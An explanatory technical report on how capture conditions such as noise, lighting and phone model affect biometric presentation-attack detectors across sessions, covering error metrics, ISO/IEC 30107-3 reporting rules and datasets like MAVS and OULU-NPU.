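# How noise, lighting and recording devices affect presentation-attack detectors across sessions

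## What these detectors do and how a new session changes their errors

Biometric verification automatically checks a claimed identity against a physical or behavioural trait, most often a face, voice or fingerprint. A person enrols once, and the system stores a template computed from that first sample. Later, it compares a fresh sample with the template and accepts the claim if the two are similar enough. Phones unlock this way, and some banks recognise callers by voice. Many online services also open accounts by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) calls this process remote identity validation.

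Because biometric comparison measures resemblance, someone may get in by holding a printed photograph of the account holder up to the camera or playing a recording of their voice into the microphone. The international testing standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture equipment "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". Some attackers want the system to take them for a particular other person, while others, such as someone on a watchlist, only want to avoid being identified.

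A bona fide presentation is the opposite of an attack. The standard's definition covers all good-faith use, including use by people with little training or skill. A live customer who takes a poor selfie in a dim hallway has made a bona fide presentation, so a system that rejects it as a fake has made an error.

A presentation-attack detector separates attacks from bona fide presentations. Voice researchers call it a countermeasure. *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2021), a survey of presentation-attack detectors for faces, describes two ways of connecting a detector to a recognition system. In a serial arrangement, the detector runs first, and only the samples that pass it go on to recognition. In a parallel arrangement, both run on every sample and the system combines their scores.

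Deepfakes, meaning synthesised or altered faces and voices, can reach a biometric system by two routes. An attacker can carry out an ordinary presentation attack by showing the deepfake on a tablet or playing it through a loudspeaker for the camera or microphone to record. Or the attacker can inject the file directly into the software, for instance through a virtual camera that the app accepts as the phone's real one. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* places injection between data capture and signal processing, and notes that it also works against traits other than the face.

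How a sample reaches the detector determines whether the surroundings can affect it. A deepfake shown on a tablet is captured by the same camera and in the same bad light as a live face, while an injected deepfake bypasses the camera and carries only traces of the recordings and software used to make it. Real users' samples always come through the sensor, so a dark room or a noisy street can make a detector reject live people even when every attack is injected.

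### From capture to decision

When someone takes a selfie, light from the scene reaches the phone's sensor, and the phone's software sets the exposure, smooths out grain and compresses the image. When someone records a voice sample, the microphone picks up the speech along with the room's echo and any traffic outside. The file that reaches the detector therefore mixes the person with the surroundings, and nothing in it labels which is which.

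The software next finds the face, crops the image and turns it into features, which are measurements that should differ between live people and fakes. Engineers used to design these by hand to detect eye blinks, the faint colour changes that a pulse causes in skin, or the texture of printed paper. Most current detectors use a neural network that learns its own features from labelled examples. The learned features work better but are harder to inspect, and Yu and colleagues warn that a network trained only on the labels "live" and "fake" may learn to rely on an unreliable clue, such as the edge of a screen.

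A test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports this. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) ran 82 face detectors from 45 developers on stored images. Some of the attack images showed a person holding up a print or a tablet, with its frame and the person's hands in view. When the researchers zoomed in until the frame and hands disappeared, errors rose for every detector. One detector, from the company Idemia, missed none of the attacks in the wider view but 2.8% of the zoomed ones at the same false-alarm rate.

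The detector computes a single score from the features. Conventions differ on whether a high score indicates an attack or a live sample. NIST had developers return a number from −1 to +1, where +1 meant certainty of an attack. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) instead uses the estimated probability that the sample is bona fide. In this report, a higher score always means "more likely live".

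The system compares the score with a threshold, τ, accepting the sample as bona fide if the score is at least τ and rejecting it otherwise. The detector's makers usually divide the available recordings into a training set, from which the detector learns, a development set, on which they choose τ, and a test set, on which they measure errors. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation* follows this method strictly, choosing τ on the development set and freezing it before testing.

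Sometimes the software produces no score because it cannot find a face or stops processing the file. Ngan and colleagues treated every such failure as a detected attack, with the maximum attack score. This policy can raise the error rate for live people considerably in poor conditions. For example, if the software failed to process 20 of 200 live people in a dark room and wrongly rejected 9 of the other 180, the error rate would be 5% without the failures. Counting them would give 29 out of 200, or 14.5%, which is much closer to what those people experienced.

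Capture conditions are everything about a recording except the person and the attack, including the light, noise, room, device and procedure, such as whether staff help line up the shot. A session is one recording occasion with its own time, place and capture conditions. In a cross-session test, researchers evaluate a detector on recordings from a session not used to train it.

### Counting the errors

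A detector can let an attack through or turn a live person away. Each error has its own rate:

APCER(τ) = attack presentations scoring τ or higher ÷ all attack presentations

BPCER(τ) = bona fide presentations scoring below τ ÷ all bona fide presentations

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) measures security as the share of attacks that succeed against the detector. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) measures inconvenience as the share of genuine presentations that the detector wrongly classifies as attacks.

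Suppose a laboratory records 200 bona fide presentations and the detector rejects 10, so BPCER is 5%. The laboratory also tries 100 printed photographs, of which 2 pass, and 100 screen replays, of which 12 pass. APCER is then 2% for prints and 12% for replays. Pooling the two would give 7%, which is too high for prints and too low for replays.

Many papers compress the results further into the average classification error rate:

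ACER(τ) = ½ × (APCER(τ) + BPCER(τ))

With the pooled APCER, the laboratory's ACER is 6%. On OULU-NPU, a widely used dataset of face videos, researchers use the APCER of the worst attack type, which here would give an ACER of 8.5% from the same 400 presentations. Two ACERs are comparable only if they use the same kind of APCER. Older papers, and many that train on one dataset and test on another, report the same average as the half total error rate (HTER).

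Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Ngan and colleagues report results for a Kakao Brain detector on an attack type that NIST has kept secret. With the threshold set to reject 1% of live people, the detector missed 7% of these attacks. With the threshold set to miss 1% of the attacks, it rejected 10.5% of live people. The first setting might suit an airport gate with long queues, and the second might suit a bank.

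The equal error rate (EER) avoids the need to choose a threshold in advance. The researcher adjusts the threshold on the test scores until APCER and BPCER are equal, then reports that shared value. Some papers call it D-EER to make clear that it measures detection, not recognition. The EER is convenient for ranking detectors because nobody has to agree on a threshold. This becomes a problem when a detector moves to new surroundings, because the EER resets the threshold using the new test scores and so doesn't show how the detector would perform at its existing threshold.

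### Score shift and loss of separation

Suppose that in the sessions behind a detector's training and development data, bona fide scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, written N(2,1), and attack scores follow N(−2,1). The developers set the threshold at 0, halfway between the two means. The detector then rejects the 2.3% of live people who score more than two standard deviations below their mean and accepts the 2.3% of attacks that score at least two standard deviations above theirs.

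A new session could lower every score by 1. The room might be dim, for example, and grain in the image might lower the score whether the face is live or printed. Bona fide scores would then follow N(1,1), so BPCER at the old threshold would rise to 15.9%, or nearly one live person in six. Attack scores would follow N(−3,1) and APCER would fall to 0.1%, so a tester who looked only at attacks would record an improvement.

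This is a score shift. The two groups are as far apart as before, but the threshold is now in the wrong place. A threshold of −1 would bring both errors back to 2.3%, so the EER, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two errors are equal, is still 2.3%. It would be worse for security if every score rose by 1, because APCER would then be 15.9% and BPCER 0.1%, again with an EER of 2.3%.

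A different session might bring the scores of live and fake faces closer together. If a cheap camera loses the fine texture that distinguishes skin from paper, live faces score lower and fakes score higher, and the means move to 1 and −1. Both errors at the old threshold become 15.9%, and so does the EER. A new threshold can't restore the lost separation; it can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Wider scatter also reduces separation. If the means stay at 2 and −2 but the standard deviation is 2, the EER is also 15.9%.

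| Session | Bona fide scores | Attack scores | BPCER at τ = 0 | APCER at τ = 0 | ACER at τ = 0 | Recomputed EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | N(2,1) | N(−2,1) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Score shift | N(1,1) | N(−3,1) | 15.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Loss of separation | N(1,1) | N(−1,1) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Both together | N(0,1) | N(−2,1) | 50.0% | 2.3% | 26.1% | 15.9% |

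The algebra shows why the EER misses the shift. Call the bona fide mean b and the attack mean a, keep both standard deviations at 1, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Then

BPCER(τ) = Φ(τ − b) and APCER(τ) = Φ(a − τ)

The two are equal when τ is the midpoint, (a + b)/2, and at that point

EER = Φ(−(b − a)/2)

The EER depends on the distance between the mean live and fake scores but not on where those means sit on the scale, so shifting all the scores by the same amount does not change it. This is true even if the scores don't follow bell curves, because any change that keeps all the scores in the same order, live and fake together, leaves the EER unchanged.

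An EER computed afresh on each test set therefore measures how well the detector would do if someone reset its threshold for that session. A bank cannot do this, because it would need a labelled batch of attacks from each customer's home. It has one threshold, chosen in advance, so a fair test of a new session keeps that threshold unchanged. Howard and colleagues tested commercial face products this way. The vendors had set the products beforehand to reject 1% of live users, and that rate rose in low light.

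Other common summary measures can also miss a score shift, as the EER does. Ngan and colleagues report APCER at a BPCER of 1%, with the threshold set on the evaluation images. In the worked example, this APCER is 4.7% both in the original session and after the score shift, but rises to 63% after the loss of separation. Setting the threshold this way is acceptable for ranking algorithms on one set of images, but it doesn't guarantee a BPCER of 1% in another room. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) instead sets the threshold at a BPCER of 1% on separate validation data, and cautions that the rate on the test data may differ slightly. When the test data come from a changed session, that difference shows how BPCER changes at a fixed threshold.

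If half of a test set comes from the original session and half from the shifted one, and a single threshold is used for both, the EER is 3.7%. Calculated separately, the EER would be 2.3% for each session. An EER pooled over several sessions therefore reflects some of the shift between them, but far less than people in the shifted session experience.

It is most informative to report both the errors at the old threshold and the recomputed EER. *Real Masks and Spoof Faces* (2021), which examines attacks on people wearing protective face masks, reports both kinds of error when it tests a detector on an unfamiliar database. It computes the HTER at a threshold carried over from the development set of the training database, and also gives the D-EER. If the error at the old threshold is high and the EER is low, the scores have shifted and a better threshold could help. If both are high, the detector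 no longer separates real faces from attacks well, and it will need retraining or a different sensor.

A cross-session test needs a fixed threshold set on recordings from the old sessions. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) describes the common practice of choosing the threshold that equalises the errors on a development set and applying it unchanged to the test set. If the development set comes from the same room and phones as the test set, the threshold is already fitted to those conditions, and the test errors won't show a score shift, just as the EER doesn't.

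### What ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires of a test

The standard fixes the vocabulary, but it also has firm views on reporting. Its reporting clauses, which Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh's *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024) reproduces in English for the Czech edition, make four rates mandatory for a detector tested as a separate component. Two of them are APCER and BPCER. The other two are non-response rates, one for attacks and one for bona fide presentations, which count the occasions when the detector gave no answer. The evaluator must define what counts as a non-response and when it contributes to the error rates. Reports must also cover:

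- the number of attack instruments and of people in the test, and whether the same people took part more than once
- how the evaluator made and used the attack instruments
- how scores and decisions led to each classification, which is where a reader should look for the origin of the threshold
- the raw counts of right and wrong classifications, broken down by attack species and by person, among other things

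A "species" is a class of attack instruments made by one recipe, such as prints from a particular printer on a particular paper. The evaluator calculates APCER separately for each species, and ISO/IEC gives an example of why. Two systems are tested with the same ten species. The first detects every presentation of nine species and misses every presentation of the tenth, for an overall detection rate of 90%. The second detects 85% of the presentations of each species. The first has the higher overall rate, but it offers no protection once an attacker discovers the tenth species. Its worst-case APCER is 100%, compared with 15% for the second system.

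The same reasoning counts against averaging the two kinds of error, as ACER does. Yu and colleagues attribute ACER to the ISO standard, and so does *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, but under the 2023 edition, reporting an aggregate of APCER and BPCER does not conform to the standard. Researchers still use ACER. The edition does allow one summary figure, BPCER at a fixed APCER. For example, BPCER20 is the BPCER when APCER is 5%, or one in twenty. It also allows a detection error trade-off plot, which shows BPCER against APCER over all thresholds. Both can hide a score shift if the evaluator derives them from the new session's own scores. A more useful recommendation here, which few face or voice papers emphasize, is to publish the distribution of scores for each attack species and for bona fide presentations, where a shift would be easy to see.

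The standard is less strict about capture conditions. It requires results to be broken down by attack and by person, but largely leaves the evaluator to decide whether to separate them by room, lighting or noise. It also requires a representative set of live test subjects and warns against making their presentations too tidy. Its example is a fingerprint test that excludes everyone whose fingers are not perfectly clean. Errors on live people may be most frequent among those whose presentations are only just good enough, so such a test would leave out cases it should count. A face test in which staff retake every dim picture has the same weakness.

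A test also needs enough people. The number of bona fide presentations should exceed the minimum set by the Rule of 30, under which a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within about 30% of the measured one. At a BPCER of 1%, that means about 3,000 independent presentations. Few sessions in research datasets come near this. In NIST's test, one attack type had only 105 images, and the lowest miss rate on it, 12%, had an uncertainty of ±6 percentage points. Small differences between two sessions of that size are weak evidence that a detector's error rate changed.

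ISO/IEC cautions that error rates are not necessarily comparable across similar tests or reproducible by another laboratory, partly because testers differ in skill and materials. It also warns, "Even slight changes in the hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless."

All of this applies to attacks at the capture device, and injected deepfakes are outside the standard's scope. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), or CEN/TS 18099, is a separate, provisional European specification for those. The test laboratory iBeta began testing products against it in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), which reports that an international counterpart is due in 2027. That counterpart, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, is a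 working draft. Another ISO/IEC project, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is at an early stage and will cover how to test and report on deepfake detectors in biometric systems.

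## Recording the same people in quiet, noisy and unevenly lit sessions

If one group of people records in a quiet room and another in a noisy street, any difference in a detector's errors may come from the people. To measure the effect of the surroundings, researchers therefore record the same people several times in different surroundings. The Multilingual Audio-Visual Smartphone dataset (MAVS) is one of the few that do this for both face and voice and also include attacks. It followed more than two decades of multi-session recording, and the earlier datasets help to explain what MAVS can and can't measure.

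### Crossed and confounded conditions in earlier datasets

BANCA is a European database of faces and voices made for research on remote banking. In *The BANCA Database and Evaluation Protocol*, Bailly-Baillière, Bengio and colleagues describe how 208 people each recorded 12 sessions over three months. Each person recorded four sessions in "controlled" conditions, four in "degraded" conditions and four in "adverse" conditions.

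The team recorded every session with a good microphone and a poor one at the same time. Microphone and scenario are therefore crossed (each microphone occurs with each scenario), so a researcher can compare the microphones within one scenario, or the scenarios with one microphone. But camera and scenario are confounded, because the team used a cheap webcam in all the degraded sessions and an expensive camera in all the others. If a face system does worse in the degraded sessions, a researcher can't tell how much of the difference the webcam caused.

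BANCA also repeats each scenario four times. A person who enrols on one day and returns on another may have a cold or a new haircut, so errors can rise even if the room hasn't changed. In BANCA's "matched controlled" test, a recognition system enrols people from session 1 and tests them on sessions 2 to 4. The "unmatched adverse" test uses the same enrolment session but tests people on sessions 10 to 12. Subtracting the first error rate from the second gives the increase in errors due to the adverse conditions, with most of the ordinary effect of returning on another day removed.

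The impostors in BANCA claimed other people's identities with their own faces and voices, so the original recordings contain no replays. Researchers later built replay tests from them. *Audio-Visual Biometric Recognition and Presentation Attack Detection* (2021), a survey by the group behind MAVS, describes one in which detectors checked whether lip movements and speech were synchronized. The best detector depended on which sessions were tested. On the controlled sessions alone, combining two synchrony measures gave lower errors than using either one. When the researchers pooled all three scenarios, one of the measures, based on a coupled hidden Markov model, had the lowest errors by itself.

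BioSecure is larger, with more than 600 people recorded over the internet, in an office, and with portable equipment indoors and outdoors. The hardware mostly changes with the place, as the camera changes with the scenario in BANCA.

SWAN comes closer to everyday phone use. *Smartphone Multi-modal Biometric Authentication* (Raghavendra, Stokkenes and colleagues, 2020) reports 150 people, six sessions and attacks with prints and electronic displays. The survey's text also gives 150 people, but its table lists 88. The devices were an iPhone 6s and an iPad Pro. The team collected the data in four geographic locations to represent a diverse population. If each person recorded at only one location, as seems likely, a difference between locations could come from the people, the rooms or both.

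The Swiss research institute Idiap recorded 44 people for its voice dataset *AVSpoof*, in four sessions several days apart with different background noise and echo. A replay attack involves two recordings, one of the victim and one that the system makes of the playback. Idiap replayed sentences from all four sessions, so the victims' recordings vary in noise and echo. But it always recorded the playback with the same good-quality microphone, while live speakers used that microphone and two phones.

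### The three MAVS sessions

Mandalapu, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual Audio-Visual Smartphone Dataset And Evaluation*, recruited 70 men and 33 women of Indian origin, aged 18 to 48, who spoke English, Hindi and Bengali. In each session, participants held five phones in turn (an iPhone 6s, iPhone 10, iPhone 11, Samsung S7 and Samsung S8) and read out sentences that an app displayed. Each language had six sentences, mostly of the kind a bank might ask for, with invented names, addresses and account numbers. A participant who completed everything made 90 recordings per session and 270 in all, so the total would be about 27,800 if all 103 did so.

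Session 1 had no background noise and even lighting, and the researchers suggest using it for enrolment. In session 2, they ran a portable fan near the participant and changed the lighting. Session 3 had uncontrolled natural noise and uneven lighting that left parts of the face dark.

The paper's account of the recordings describes session 2's lighting as uniform, though different from session 1's, but its face recognition results describe the lighting in both sessions 2 and 3 as non-uniform. A comparison of sessions 1 and 2 might therefore test a change in brightness or colour, or it might test the effect of shadows. The account of the sessions also gives no light levels or SNR, so another laboratory could not recreate the conditions closely.

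Noise and lighting change together from session to session, but this confound is less serious for detectors that use only the voice or only the face, because a microphone doesn't record light and a camera doesn't record sound. From session 1 to session 2, the main change for a voice detector is the added fan, and for a face detector it is the lamps. The noise may still affect a face detector somewhat, since people tend to raise their voices over a fan, which changes how their mouths move. If a detector that combines face and voice makes more errors in session 3, the total error rate isn't enough to tell whether the noise or the shadows contributed more to the increase.

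Participants used the phones, languages and sentences in the same order in every session. That helps when comparing sessions, because the Samsung S8, for example, always comes at the same point. It is less helpful for comparing phones, since practice or tiredness could affect the recordings made on whichever phone comes last.

A more important limitation is that MAVS has only one session of each kind. Without a second quiet, evenly lit session, researchers cannot measure how much errors rise just because people come back another day, as they can with BANCA's repeated sessions.

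### Recognition across the three sessions

Mandalapu and colleagues used the three sessions to test recognition without attacks, so they report an EER rather than a D-EER. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where false matches between different people are as frequent as failures to match one person's own recordings.

The study tested three speaker recognisers and three face recognisers. X-vectors use a neural network to turn a recording of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers that describes the voice. I-vectors do the same with an older statistical method, and DltResNet is another neural network. Local binary patterns (LBP) are a hand-designed method that describes image texture by comparing each pixel with its neighbours and counting the resulting patterns. FaceNet and ArcFace are neural networks trained on large collections of faces.

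| Enrolment and test sessions | i-vector | x-vector | DltResNet | LBP | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5.31% | 5.31% | 4.85% | 5.39% | 0.26% | 3.42% |
| 2 and 2 | 4.13% | 3.51% | 4.32% | 6.81% | 0.24% | 4.34% |
| 3 and 3 | 5.16% | 5.23% | 4.53% | 4.43% | 0.21% | 1.43% |
| 1 and 2 | 11.52% | 11.18% | 10.69% | 24.28% | 0.89% | 6.68% |
| 1 and 3 | 10.35% | 10.84% | 9.56% | 44.73% | 2.22% | 5.60% |
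| 2 and 3 | 10.51% | 9.96% | 9.50% | 41.55% | 1.65% | 6.81% |

Swapping the enrolment and test sessions changes these figures by less than 0.3 percentage points.

The x-vector EER doubles from 5.31% within session 1 to 10.84% between sessions 1 and 3, even though the network's training data included speech with added noise and echo. The noise in session 3 probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because every pair of different sessions gives an EER of about 10% or 11%, including sessions 2 and 3, which are both noisy. Those two sessions have different kinds of noise, a fan in one and natural noise in the other, so a mismatch in noise could still be responsible. Recording on different days could also raise the EER, and separating the two effects would require a second quiet session.

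Noise did not raise the errors when both recordings contained it. The x-vector EER is 3.51% within the fan session, lower than within the quiet session. Mandalapu and colleagues conclude that the recognisers characterise the noise and use it to recognise people. The noise could help only if it sounded different from person to person. Two recordings from one person's sitting share the position of the fan and the layout of the room, while recordings of different people come from different sittings, so a recogniser might be matching the sittings as well as the voices. This is a reasonable explanation for the low EER, but the experiment doesn't test it.

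The face results depend far more on the method. LBP's error rises from 5.39% within session 1 to 44.73% between sessions 1 and 3, close to the 50% expected from guessing. FaceNet's error on the same pair of sessions is only 2.22%, although this is more than eight times its error within session 1. LBP and FaceNet have higher error between sessions 1 and 3 than between sessions 1 and 2, but ArcFace shows the opposite, so which session is harder for face recognition depends on the method.

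Changing phones could raise error rates even more than changing sessions. When enrolment and test used the same iPhone, the x-vector EER was below 2%. It was 7.37% or 8.55% when both used the same Samsung, and 12.3% to 15.5% when one used an iPhone and the other a Samsung. FaceNet's EER stayed below 1% for every pair of phones.

The team also averaged the FaceNet and x-vector scores. Between sessions 1 and 3, the combined EER was 10.46%, almost as high as the EER for voice alone and nearly five times FaceNet's. A plain average gives more influence to the score with the wider numerical range, which here was probably the voice score.

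These recognition results don't predict how well an attack detector would cope with session 3. A recogniser should ignore everything about a recording except who is in it, while a detector has to find traces of a screen, a loudspeaker or a synthesiser, which can be in the details a recogniser ignores. With its threshold set for one false match in a thousand, FaceNet accepted 96.87% of replayed faces as the person shown. Poor lighting and refilming the face from a monitor both hardly changed its scores. The x-vector system accepted 25.93% of replayed voices and failed to match 6.4% of people's own recordings.

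LBP's collapse in recognition makes an LBP-based detector an obvious candidate for a cross-session test, though it doesn't prove that the detector would collapse too. Mandalapu and colleagues included one among their detectors.

### How well the baseline detectors found the attacks

To make the replays, the researchers played recordings on a Dell monitor and Logitech loudspeakers and recorded the playback with the Samsung S8. They also made synthesised attacks that go into the system digitally. For faces, they chose pairs of similar-looking participants and used FSGAN, a face-swapping program, to put one participant's face over the other's. They made 97 of these videos, all from session 1 Samsung S8 recordings of people reading the same sentence. For voices, they used a WaveNet vocoder, a neural network that generates a speech waveform from acoustic measurements.

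MAVS assigns 35% of its participants to training, 35% to development and 30% to testing, or roughly 36, 36 and 31 people. Nobody appears in more than one group, so a detector can't do well by memorizing individual faces or voices. However, the replay equipment and the phone that recorded the replays are the same in all three groups. MAVS also has no published split that keeps a session out of training, whereas OULU-NPU has a standard test with an unseen session.

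The two voice detectors came from ASVspoof 2019, a public competition in detecting fake speech. Both measure how sound energy is spread across frequencies in short slices of the recording, one using LFCC features and the other CQCC. Each detector fits one statistical model to live speech and another to attacks, then compares how well each matches a new recording. The two face detectors feed either LBP or colour texture features into a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Mandalapu and colleagues report the following errors for these four detectors and for a combination that adds the scores of the CQCC and colour texture detectors.

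| Attack | Detector | D-EER | BPCER at 5% APCER | BPCER at 10% APCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice replay | LFCC | 44.14% | 100% | 93.15% |
| Voice replay | CQCC | 20.49% | 45.63% | 36.89% |
| Speech synthesis | LFCC | 14.00% | 39.82% | 20.38% |
| Speech synthesis | CQCC | 14.08% | 40.77% | 22.33% |
| Face replay | LBP | 4.96% | 5.07% | 1.28% |
| Face replay | Colour texture | 2.15% | 1.35% | 0.32% |
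| Face swap | LBP | 2.99% | 1.74% | 1.15% |
| Face swap | Colour texture | 2.54% | 0.83% | 0.26% |
| Face and voice replay | Combined | 16.99% | 38.83% | 30.10% |
| Face and voice synthesis | Combined | 11.87% | 32.04% | 15.54% |

(The paper calls the last two measures BPCER_5 and BPCER_10; the first is ISO/IEC's BPCER20.)

The LFCC detector would have to reject every live speaker to stop 95% of replays. The CQCC detector did better, but it would still have to reject almost half of live speakers to stop as many. Both face detectors had a D-EER below 5% for each kind of attack. The combined detector was slightly better than the voice detector but much worse than the face detector, so using the face detector alone would have worked better.

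Mandalapu and colleagues suggest that the gap between face and voice may arise because the voice detectors judged whole recordings, while the face detectors judged individual video frames. This difference seems unlikely to explain much of the gap. A whole recording normally contains more evidence than a single frame. The face and voice detectors also use different features and classifiers, and monitors and loudspeakers leave different traces.

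The voice figures also have a wide margin of error. Nearly all the voice BPCERs are multiples of 1/103, which suggests that the tests used about 103 of the thousands of live recordings available. With that many, the 45.63% for CQCC would have a 95% margin of error of roughly ±10 percentage points, and more if several recordings came from the same person.

### Attacks from one phone and one session

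The live recordings in MAVS cover almost every combination of person, phone, session and language, but the attacks do not. All the replays went through the Samsung S8's camera and microphone, and all the face swaps started from that phone's session 1 videos. The paper does not specify which phones and sessions supplied the live recordings for the detector tests, and the results can mean quite different things depending on which were used.

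Suppose the live recordings came evenly from all five phones. A program that could recognise a Samsung S8 recording, but knew nothing about attacks, would then have a useful clue. It could accept everything from the other four phones and accept a randomly chosen share p of the Samsung S8 recordings. More generally, if the live recordings are spread evenly over k combinations of phone and session and all the attacks belong to one of them, then

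APCER = p and BPCER = (1 − p)/k

The two error rates are equal when p = 1/(k + 1). With five phones, the D-EER is 1/6, or 16.7%, which is lower than the better voice detector's 20.49% on replays. The face swaps came from one phone and one session, so if the live videos covered all phones and sessions, k would be 15 and the D-EER would be 1/16, or 6.25%. The real face detectors had D-EERs of 2.5% to 3.0%, so in that case they must have used more than the phone and session, but it would still be unclear how much of their success came from detecting the face swap. Clues like the phone and session are called shortcuts when they predict the label only because of how the researchers collected the data.

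The live recordings might instead have come only from the Samsung S8 in session 1. A detector could not then use the phone or session to identify the face swaps, but the results would apply only to one phone in a quiet, well-lit room.

Mandalapu and colleagues compare quiet with noise and uniform light with shadow in their recognition results, but they don't break the detection errors down by session.

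### Cross-session tests that MAVS could support

Because the live recordings are crossed, researchers could measure BPCER by session without recording anything new. They could train a detector on session 1 live recordings and attacks, both from the Samsung S8, and set the threshold on the development group's session 1 recordings. With the threshold fixed, they would calculate BPCER for the test group in each of the three sessions. Limiting the live training data to the Samsung S8 would stop the detector from using the phone to identify replays.

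With about 31 people in the test group and 18 sentences each, each session would have roughly 560 live recordings. These recordings aren't independent, since a soft voice or a heavy beard could cause all 18 of one person's recordings to fail, so the margin of error should reflect the variation between people. Because each person appears in all three sessions, researchers can measure how each person's score changes, which removes the effect of many differences between people.

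The same detector could then run on live session 1 recordings from the other four phones, and then on those phones' recordings from sessions 2 and 3. This would give separate estimates for a changed session, a changed phone and both at once. If the fan and an iPhone each raised BPCER by 5 percentage points on its own, the two together might add 10 points or much more. Customers commonly use phones new to the detector in noisy rooms, so the combined effect would be worth measuring.

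Tests of deepfake speech more often vary the attack. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) describes a common setup in which researchers pair one type of bona fide speech, such as clean read speech, with the output of each of several synthesisers and calculate an EER for each pair. With MAVS, researchers could instead pair one set of synthesised voices with the live speech from each session. Each EER would have its own threshold, which would hide a shift in scores between sessions, so BPCER at the session 1 threshold should appear next to it.

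No cross-session detection results on MAVS seem to have appeared since the dataset's release.

Even a careful analysis of BPCER would leave a large question open. If live faces score lower in session 3, the cause could be a score shift or a loss of separation. Both gave the same BPCER in the earlier worked example, so it takes attacks recorded in session 3 to tell them apart. In terms of mean scores, the loss of separation is

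(live₁ − attack₁) − (live₃ − attack₃)

where the subscripts are session numbers. MAVS has no face swaps from session 3 to supply the last term, and the paper doesn't tie the replays to any of the three sessions' light and noise.

### What a fully crossed dataset would need

A fully crossed version of MAVS would include attacks for each phone under each condition. It would need all nine pairings of the three kinds of background sound with the three kinds of lighting to separate the effects of noise and light on a detector that combines face and voice. With five phones, that makes 45 combinations. Repeating each on a second day, to measure the ordinary change between sessions, brings the total to 90 live recordings per person if everyone reads one sentence each time. That is a third of the 270 required of each MAVS participant. The extra work would be in changing the room so often and bringing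 people back for a second day.

The laboratory would also have to make 90 matching replays per person, or 9,270 for a group of 103, although the participants wouldn't need to be present. It could use one clean recording of each person as the source, since an attacker would presumably choose the best one available. Varying the phone and session used for that source would multiply the number of replays by 15. Detectors that use only the face or only the voice would need three conditions instead of nine. That would mean 30 live recordings and 30 replays per person.

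## Tests that hold out a session, a camera or an attack device

OULU-NPU, a face dataset from 2017, is close to the fully crossed design. Researchers at the University of Oulu and Northwestern Polytechnical University filmed 55 people with the front cameras of six phones in three sessions, each with its own location and lighting. They made the attacks with two printers and two displays. Every combination of person, phone and session has a live video and an attack from each printer and display, whereas all the replays in MAVS came through one phone. Like MAVS, OULU-NPU has no repeated session, so it can't be used to measure the ordinary effect of returning on another day.

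*A Competition on Generalized Software-based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Mobile Scenarios* (Boulkenafet, Komulainen and colleagues, 2017) describes the dataset's first use, in a contest between 13 teams. Several methods had made no errors in the two previous face competitions, but later studies found that most such methods did badly in more realistic conditions. For this contest, the organisers kept some conditions out of training.

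In leave-one-condition-out testing, researchers sort the recordings by one condition, such as the phone, train the detector on recordings from every phone except one, and test it on recordings from the phone they left out. Ideally, they repeat this until they have left out each phone once.

### The four OULU-NPU protocols

All four protocols use the same 20 people for training, 15 for development and 20 for testing. They differ in what they withhold.

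| Protocol | Training and development | Test | Live and attack videos in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: new session | Sessions 1 and 2 | Session 3 | 120 and 480 |
| 2: new attack devices | Printer 1, display 1 | Printer 2, display 2 | 360 and 720 |
| 3: new phone | Five phones | Sixth phone | 60 and 240 per phone |
| 4: all of these | Sessions 1 and 2, five phones, printer 1, display 1 | Session 3, sixth phone, printer 2, display 2 | 20 and 40 per phone |

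Researchers run protocols 3 and 4 six times, withholding a different phone each time, and report the mean and standard deviation. Protocol 1 always uses session 3 for testing, so its results don't show whether session 1 or 2 would have been harder.

The threshold equalises the two error rates on the development set, which comes from the same sessions, phones and attack devices as the training set. Protocol 1 is therefore a proper cross-session test with a fixed threshold.

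Published counts of the dataset's videos differ. Boulkenafet and colleagues count 4,950, as does Khan (2026) in *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators*, who lists 990 live videos and 3,960 attacks. Costa-Pazo, Jiménez-Cabello and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Presentation Attack Detection*, list 1,980 live videos and 3,960 attacks, or 5,940 in all. The 990 extra live videos match the number of combinations of person, phone and session (55 × 6 × 3), so the larger count probably includes a second live video for each combination, which the four protocols don't use.

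### Error rates since 2017

The Spanish research centre GRADIANT won the competition with a system that combined colour, texture and motion, using hand-designed features simple enough to run on a phone. The system's ACER was 6.9% on protocol 1, 2.5% on protocol 2, 3.8% on protocol 3 and 10.0% on protocol 4.

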